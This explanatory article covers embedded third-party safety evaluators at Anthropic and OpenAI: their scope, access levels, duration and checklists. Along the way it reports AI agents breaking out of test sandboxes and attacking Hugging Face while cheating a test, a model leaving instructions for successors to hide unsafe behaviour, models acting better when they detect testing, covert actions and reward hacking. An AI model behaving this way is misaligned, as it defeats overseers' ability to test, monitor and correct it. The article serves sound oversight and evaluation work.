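# Embedded third-party safety evaluators at AI labs: access, funding and reporting

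## What embedded evaluators are and how they came into AI labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works temporarily inside an AI company to assess its models or safety practices. Evaluators work for another organisation, usually a nonprofit or specialist firm, but they use the company's offices and machines and see at least part of what its own researchers see. OpenAI calls them "embedded assessors".

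Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. It said this access lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic added that there are not yet any standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

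Most descriptions of the role focus on employee-level (or "employee-like") access, meaning roughly the same access to tools, documents, models and colleagues as the company's own staff doing similar work. An evaluator can work inside a company without this level of access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would work on site and see information that outside evaluators have generally not had, but that this was still not comparable to employee-level access.

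### What there is to examine inside a lab

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts in training to improve the model's outputs. The first stage of training uses mostly text. In later reinforcement learning runs, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the results, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earned a high score. These runs make models more capable, but they can also teach a model to satisfy the grader in ways its developer never intended. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that focuses on "scheming" (a model covertly working against its developers), has studied this with OpenAI. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that work showed that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

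Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. By comparing checkpoints, an evaluator can find out when an unwanted behavior appeared. The public normally has access only to a late checkpoint. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is often the best available clue to why a model did something, though it may omit the real reasons. The Transluce staff at OpenAI will be able to read the raw chain of thought.

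A risk report is a company's published argument about how dangerous its models are and why the risk is acceptable. A safety case is a more formal, structured argument by the company, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It rests on claims that others can test, such as the claim that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' controls. Apollo Research will examine that question, among others, at OpenAI. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building embedded evaluations entirely around such claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify.

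### Red-teamers, testers and auditors

AI companies already used outsiders before 2026, and the role of embedded evaluators overlaps with theirs. For example, companies hire red-teamers to find prompts or situations that make a model misbehave and to report the failures so they can be fixed. Embedded evaluators may do this too. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has red-teaming among its tasks at Anthropic. But an embedded evaluator can also ask whether the company would have noticed a failure itself, and what it did the last time something similar happened.

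A pre-release tester can only send inputs to a nearly finished model through an interface and read the outputs, and knows little about how the company trained the model or uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, points out that most third-party evaluation has taken this form, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models inside the company. Wherever tests take place, their results are also hard to generalize. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions that reach much beyond the specific settings of the test.

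Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why examining the final checkpoint is not enough. First, some of the worst harms could come from a model that the company uses internally long before release. A misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor, for example. Second, many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself, including whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Third, a model may be able to recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which can change how it behaves. The first two reasons support placing evaluators inside the company. The third supports it less clearly, because a model can also recognise a test run by an insider, though an insider may be able to examine records of ordinary use, when the model was not being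 tested.

Comparing embedded evaluators to financial auditors is misleading, though it is the comparison that comes most easily to people outside the field. An auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that others wrote and signs a formal opinion, but embedded evaluators have no such standards to apply. Anthropic prefers to compare them to bank examiners. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company reasons that regulators place examiners inside a large bank because the bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, and it admits that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is authority, since the state sends the bank examiner, whereas the AI company chooses and invites its evaluators. Experts have raised this as a concern about independence, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside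 Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### From the 2023 pilots to a desk at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has been involved at nearly every stage of this history. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, and in 2023 that team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. The team received several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them (train them further to see what they might be made to do), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that a reliable judgement would need experiments with both fine-tuning and the released version.

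When people described these exercises as audits, METR objected. It called them informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and said they provided no meaningful oversight. The work took place under confidentiality agreements, METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to influence a release. A METR staff member later wrote that the labs' willingness to share access and information limited the work more than METR's own capacity did, and gave an embedded METR employee observing a lab's processes as an example of something that would take relatively little of METR's labour.

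In 2024, a Redwood Research scientist became a contractor at Anthropic with employee-level access, to run experiments on scheming with Claude 3 Opus that outside access did not allow. The scientist received no equity, accepted a standard confidentiality clause, and recommended the arrangement to other labs, partly because it might free researchers from the influence that comes with being an employee. A critic replied that most of the conflict of interest would remain, because anyone who hopes to have such access again has a reason to go easy on the company that grants it. The two did not resolve this disagreement, and the critic's concern applies more strongly to evaluators, whose job is to judge the company.

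Meanwhile, METR gained more access to Anthropic's internal evidence. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the report without redactions. That month, METR also disclosed that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents.

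### Why the idea took hold in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. According to The Decoder, he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, whose technical inspections aircraft must pass before they ship.

The incidents of July made that look insufficient. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) were taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI when they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had entered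 the real systems of outside organisations. METR helped to examine the OpenAI case and also took up Anthropic's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the OpenAI investigation gave researchers six days on site.

In both cases, the agents did their damage during the companies' own testing, not in a product that customers had bought. Apollo Research argued that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because its causes arose much earlier in development. This is strong evidence that the older form of testing is done at the wrong stage, but weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had full access and did not prevent it.

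Amodei (2026) published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on safety can keep up. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

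Embedded evaluators were the first step of Amodei's plan, ahead of coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Each leading company would commit to "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The team would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intend. The assessment would cover "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Critics later measured the agreements against these terms. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows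 the practices it claims to follow. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its rivals, and he asked governments to require the same of other companies.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that the subject had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought giving independent evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same. The phrase "employee-like access" is Altman's own, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

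Some readers were skeptical of the essay, which came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described reactions ranging from "marketing ploy" to the complaint that slowing down is nowhere near enough. Whatever the motive, both companies had made a public promise specific enough to check.

### The first agreements

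Anthropic signed first, entering a partnership with Accenture on 18 September that Faculty leads. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, has a lower tier of access and the much smaller task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

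OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. The blogger thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and Goodfire is a borderline case under the definition above.

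The OpenAI agreements fall short of Amodei's terms. They are pilots with narrow subjects, whereas he had asked for ongoing access. thezvi observed that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first duty on Amodei's list. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had dictated different terms to each assessor, and Transluce itself says that its access is not employee-like. OpenAI replied, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. METR's position at Anthropic comes much closer to the original promise, but thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December) that neither company was fully delivering the promised employee-like access, largely because both have intellectual property to protect.

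*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) returns to embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. The other large developers have so far made only voluntary promises, and weaker ones. Google, Meta and xAI (under the name SpaceXAI) joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. The pledge does not require the auditor to work on-site. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto. Google DeepMind had also begun a different experiment in August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a way to run confidential tests in cryptographically secured environments, which may make outside testing more trustworthy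 but does not place evaluators inside the lab. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he backed the argument without outlining any policy.

The table shows how far each of the five companies had gone by early December 2026. A company can sign an agreement without announcing it, so "none known" does not mean "none", especially for Meta and xAI.

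| Lab | Promised | Signed or begun | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 September: ongoing, employee-like access for embedded evaluators. September: White House Accord. | 18 September: partnership with Accenture, led by Faculty. 15 October: employee-like access for six METR staff; SecureBio reviewing part of a risk report; early talks with Hugging Face. | Amodei; Anthropic; NDTV |
| OpenAI | 12 September: evaluators with employee-like access. September: White House Accord. | 16 November: agreements with Apollo Research (four months), METR (one reinforcement learning run), Transluce (six weeks from early December) and Goodfire. A second METR assessment and a longer Transluce one are intended but not final. | Outlook India; thezvi; Transluce |
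| Google | September: support from Hassabis for Amodei's proposal. September: White House Accord. | No embedded agreement known. 27 August: pilot of double-blind testing from outside. | Alberto; NPR; Isaac and colleagues |
| Meta | September: White House Accord. | None known. | NPR |
| xAI | September: "Dario is right", with no specific commitment. September: White House Accord. | None known. | Outlook India; NPR |

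## Agreeing the questions, the team and the timetable

Before evaluators enter a lab, they and the company agree on a scope, meaning the questions, models and period the evaluation will cover. This agreement limits what the evaluation can find. Evaluators who have agreed to study one training run may have no right to see the records of another. Under the OpenAI protocols that thezvi quotes, every engagement starts from an agreed scope, and the parties settle access, resources and safety arrangements to fit it.

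The company has the stronger negotiating position because nobody can enter without its consent. OpenAI also published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work on 22 September, eight weeks before it announced its first agreements (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, recalled watching external auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements to access and scope. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Some negotiation would still be needed with that access, because a small team has to choose where to start, but evaluators could look around before choosing their questions.

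### One model or the whole company

A narrow evaluation covers a single model or training run. This makes it easier to finish and its result easier to interpret, but it leaves out much of what the company does with its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered whole companies. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by not releasing a model.

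METR's current work at Anthropic is similarly broad. The six METR staff there can assess the company's models, safety practices and risk management, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. At OpenAI, METR will study one reinforcement learning run. METR brings the same expertise to both companies, so the difference in scope comes from what each was willing to agree to.

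Anthropic's other two partnerships are narrower or less settled. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, having already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic gives SecureBio the lowest of three tiers of access, meant for narrowly scoped investigations, and will consider expanding its role after the review. The review can test whether the chapter's argument is sound, but Anthropic has already decided what the chapter discusses. NDTV reports that Faculty's planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. These are kinds of work more than questions, so it is hard to say in advance when the work would be finished.

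### Testing claims or searching for problems

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is the clearest example of an evaluation built around named claims. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control:

- Training gave models no reason to subvert these mechanisms.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming fail to provoke subversion.
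- No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using the model.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The last claim supports the two before it. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, finding no subversion in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence that it had never tried. Apollo will work in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims.

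Apollo Research's principles for this kind of evaluation draw partly on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Testing a company's claims makes it hard for the company to change them after the results come in. But evaluators may miss a problem that nobody thought to write a claim about, and the wording of each claim matters. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The verdict on a claim could depend on whether this counts as "subversion", so the parties should define the term before they look at the evidence.

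The alternative is an open search. OpenAI used a version of this in earlier outside testing, in which teams applied their own methods to a particular capability. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists long-running autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking among the subjects tested for GPT-5. METR's new assessment is an open search of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. An open search can find things nobody expected, but one that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless readers know where the evaluators looked and how hard.

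In October, METR had proposed a much larger alignment assessment than the one agreed. Mother Jones reports that the proposal set out a comprehensive way to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, with experiments that would ideally use the codebase and infrastructure available to an employee studying similar questions. According to thezvi, METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than this proposal, which it describes as "a broad survey of misalignment".

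The difference matters most for incidents. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 at OpenAI showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. METR will see monitoring records for the selected run, which may explain some such behaviour, but it has no general right to investigate incidents outside that run. The AI policy lawyer Nathan Calvin called METR's scope "extremely narrow", though he thought the four collaborations reasonable as a first step. METR will not be able to say how common misalignment is across OpenAI's models, but there is a case for starting with the largest run, since new kinds of misbehaviour may well appear there first.

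Transluce will instead review the quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after the first stage of training, looking at how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer intended). This review is sensible because OpenAI relies on such tests and knows they can mislead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about whether they are being tested. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use. A test can therefore rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Transluce will have transcripts from training and evaluation runs, but it does not list records of ordinary use among its materials, and without those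 it would be hard to check for this error.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will help them monitor and debug training runs. This could make the models safer, but outsiders will learn little from it about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

### Fixed terms and standing teams

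A fixed term gives the company and the evaluators a deadline and lets them renegotiate conditions that worked badly. It also makes the result depend on what happens during that period. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, with access limited to agreed models, periods and claims, so it may not see how the company trains the next model. Transluce's six weeks run from early December into January, so the staff who could answer its questions may be away for the Christmas and New Year holidays.

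METR's position at Anthropic has no announced end date. A team that stays can compare one model with the next, see whether the company fixes a problem, and return to a question when new evidence appears. Apollo Research argues for embedding evaluators because serious failures can arise well before the final checkpoint, which is also a reason for evaluators to stay. The drawback is that they come to know and depend on the people they judge, though rotating staff could reduce this.

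### Changing the scope and choosing the team

Evaluators often learn what they should have asked only after they begin, so who can change the scope matters almost as much as the scope itself. At OpenAI, METR can change direction without permission as long as it stays within the selected run and the agreed access. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Publicity gives OpenAI more reason to avoid unreasonable refusals, but six weeks leaves little time to dispute them.

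An agreement could avoid some of these disputes by naming the findings that automatically widen the scope. For instance, if Apollo found a clear attempt at subversion in one model, it could gain the right to examine the models trained just before and after it. None of the published terms describe such a trigger. It would need to be specific, because the company fears that a loose trigger would let a narrow study spread into sensitive material.

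The choice of people can also narrow an evaluation. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for a company giving outsiders access to its systems. But if OpenAI can reject people without publishing its reasons, it could also exclude a capable critic, so evaluators should ask for written reasons for any refusal.

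### What the teams have time to do

The table gives the scope, team and duration of each engagement. "Not known" means that the published accounts do not give a figure.

| Engagement | Scope | Team | Duration | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | 6 | No end date known | CNA; NDTV |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | Not known | Not known | NDTV |
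| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Not known | One review; length not known | NDTV |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | 6 | 4 months; start date not known | Apollo Research; UA.News |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a separate assessment of monitoring is not yet agreed | Not known | Not known | thezvi |
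| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Not known | 6 weeks from early December; about 8 more intended in early 2027 | Transluce; thezvi |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs through interpretability | Not known | Not known | ITPro; thezvi |

Six people working full time for four months give Apollo 24 person-months. An even split allows six person-months for each of the four claims, or four and a half if learning the company's systems and writing two reports take a quarter of the time. Transluce gets about 1.4 person-months from each person it sends, so it would need 17 people to match Apollo's total. METR's team at Anthropic would provide 72 person-months a year if all six members worked there full time, but it would have a whole company to examine.

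Earlier exercises show that small teams can find real problems when the target is narrow. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned agents and found new vulnerabilities. That took six person-weeks, and Apollo has time for about 17 exercises of this size.

Showing that something has never happened takes much more work. Suppose evaluators read randomly chosen records of internal use to test the claim that models have not attempted subversion. If they find no attempts in *n* records, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. At 50 records a day, six person-months of 20 working days each would cover about 6,000 records. Finding no attempts in them would still allow a rate of up to about 500 per million records, even assuming the reader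 recognises every attempt. A single clear case would refute the claim, so short engagements are much better at disproving a company's safety claims than at confirming them.

Evaluators can search more records by having AI agents read them, or by looking first where trouble seems likely. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents because there was so much material. Three people had six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. People therefore still have to check much of what the agents report.

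Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team at Anthropic is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of practice. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. Six people are too few to cover the whole company, but they can still investigate several important questions well, provided they say which ones they left out.

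### OpenAI's safety commitments

As thezvi pointed out, none of the four OpenAI pilots is designed to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. That would mean comparing a specific promise, such as one to monitor certain uses of a model or to complete a test before release, with records of what staff did. Apollo's work comes closest, because it examines internal use and whether the company could detect subversion. But finding that a model does or doesn't subvert OpenAI's controls wouldn't show whether the company had kept its promises.

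Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to the assessors' "very narrow scopes", Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI describes the pilots as a first phase, focused on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, and says more engagements will follow. It also says the pilots support its commitment under the White House Accord to independent assessment of its safety controls. thezvi found that claim plausible, but noticed that OpenAI cited the Accord and not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

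Starting with narrow studies is a reasonable way to learn how embedding works. Transluce's planned second assessment would go somewhat further, covering OpenAI's conduct as well as its tests, because it would include information on how test results affect the company's decisions to release models. It would still not check whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. For that, OpenAI would need to sign an agreement that lists the commitments to be checked and gives an assessor the records needed to check them.

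## Deciding which models, data and systems evaluators can see

Once the parties agree on the questions, they have to decide what evidence the evaluators can use to answer them. "Employee-level access" is too vague to settle this because access varies within a company, and an engineer who trains models can usually open code that a policy adviser can't. Anthropic made the phrase more definite by using its own risk assessment teams as the standard for METR's access. It also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other agreements could name a comparable team, then list what that team can open.

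A written list also helps when a company refuses something, because the evaluators can then report exactly what they lacked. After its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR concluded that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors.

### A checklist for employee-level access

The table breaks employee-level access into items that the parties can negotiate one by one.

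| What evaluators may need | What they cannot find out without it |
|---|---|
| Released and unreleased models | Whether the company's most capable models, which staff may already be using, behave worse than the public ones |
| Versions without safety training or filters | Whether a model that refuses a dangerous request would be able to carry it out |
| Checkpoints | When in training a behaviour appeared |
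| Weights or activations | Whether a model recognises a test without writing that it does |
| Training data, code and rewards | Whether training encouraged the behaviour |
| The company's own test results | Whether the company published only the favourable ones |
| Incident and monitoring records | Whether models have misbehaved in real work, and how soon staff noticed |
| Internal documents and messages | What staff knew about a problem, and whether the company kept its commitments |
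| Computing power | Whether a rare failure ever happens, and whether a suspected cause is the real one |
| Equipment and accounts | Whether the company's internal tools work as staff describe |
| Time | Whether a longer search would have found more |

Evaluators also need to talk to staff, who can explain the records and mention others that the evaluators did not know existed.

The access evaluators need most depends on the question they are investigating. In July 2026, METR described what independent researchers would need to do to explain an incident like the Hugging Face attack, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They would have to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and read complete transcripts. They would also search the training data with AI classifiers to estimate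 how often similar incidents occurred during training. An even more thorough test is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. Ablations can require a lot of computing power, so evaluators who had every document but little computing power might propose a cause without being able to confirm it.

One of the models in that attack was an unreleased research prototype, which evaluators with access only to public models could not have tested. The Decoder also reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Evaluators need dated monitoring records to measure a delay like that.

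AI companies have already shared some of these items with outside evaluators. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Anthropic has shared internal documents for METR's reviews of its risk reports. METR wrote that in 2025 these included a draft review of the report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such a draft is valuable because it may record doubts that the company's experts had about the published argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on five passages missing from a public report, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But in a document review, evaluators see mainly what the company decides to send them or what they think to ask for,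 whereas employees can look around for themselves.

### Three levels of access to a model

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access for outsiders who test what a model can do. Each level sets how much access the testers get to the model, how much information they get about it, and how much time they have.

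With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access opens the model fully, so evaluators can read and change its activations (the numbers it computes as it produces each word). They can also use gradients, which indicate how a small change to the model or its input would change the result.

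| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, the chain of thought and versions without safety training | Minimal: for example, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), subjects covered in training, and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and new models that pose little risk |
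| AL2 | Adds grey-box access: fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Substantial: adds how the company ran its own tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | Adds white-box access: activations, gradients and the safety filters themselves | Comprehensive: adds full test reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

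Each higher level of access lets evaluators use new methods. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators with black-box access would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If they can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, they can calculate the chance of that exact answer even if it never appears in testing. If they can fine-tune the model, a little extra training may bring out an ability that it otherwise hides or refuses to use. Access to activations lets them look for signs of deception in the model's internal computation.

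Charnock and colleagues matched their access levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms. The Code does treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues found that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had a week or less, and they found no leading company that had given more than 20 days. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

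The embedded agreements give evaluators more time. Apollo's four months at OpenAI include more than 80 working days, and Transluce's six weeks include 30 before subtracting holidays. However, one kind of access can't easily replace another. An evaluator with only a week has little use for thousands of pages of documents. A complete copy of the training data would not make up for a lack of white-box access either, because black-box tests can miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) even when evaluators know what the model was trained on.

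Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 safely. They based the levels on public accounts of past evaluations, so companies may have privately given evaluators more access than those accounts show. The levels also have a narrower purpose than embedded evaluation. Even AL3 does not include staff messages or records of how a company handled a particular incident. An evaluator with AL3 access could know the model thoroughly and still be unable to tell whether the company had kept a promise. An agreement could use the levels to define access to the model and list company records separately.

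### Why interface-only testing is becoming less reliable

A test is evidence about real use only if the model behaves roughly the same way in both. Models now often notice when they are being tested. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test.

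This creates a problem that more testing can't solve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 24% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises half of its tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 13%. A second model that misbehaves in 13% of cases, whether or not it suspects a test, will get the same score, but in real use it would misbehave about half as often as the first. Evaluators who see only the outputs cannot tell the two models apart, and repeating the same tests would only make the 13% estimate more precise.

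Researchers can change whether a model treats a situation as a test and see whether its behaviour changes too. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with o3 by editing its chain of thought and measuring how often it took covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately breaking rules. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. An evaluator with ordinary interface access could not have run this experiment, because it requires control over the model's reasoning as well as the prompt.

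The same project shows how evaluation awareness can make a safety measure look better than it is. After the researchers trained o3 to follow written rules against covert action, its rate of such action fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports. But the training also made the model mention more explicitly that it might be in a test, so the researchers could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

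Reading the chain of thought reveals that a model suspects it is being tested only if the model writes this down. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in Mythos Preview with a tool that turns activations into text and with probes, which are simple detectors trained to find a pattern in the activations. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. If those figures are about right, evaluators who had only the chain of thought would have missed most of the evaluation awareness. Apollo expects the gap to grow because more capable models should be better at concealing what they have noticed.

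Anthropic has also used a technique called steering to suppress the activations associated with recognising a test, so that the model is more likely to behave as if it were in real use. When it did this, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The result for Sonnet 4.5 was similar, but even then the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer, so evaluation awareness explained only part of its good behaviour.

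Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should receive, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. Its general rule is that external evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. For example, if a company steers its models in its own tests, external evaluators should be able to do the same. This is a good rule for an embedded agreement because both sides can check whether it is being followed. The company's published account of its tests usually describes the methods it used, so the evaluators can ask for those methods by name.

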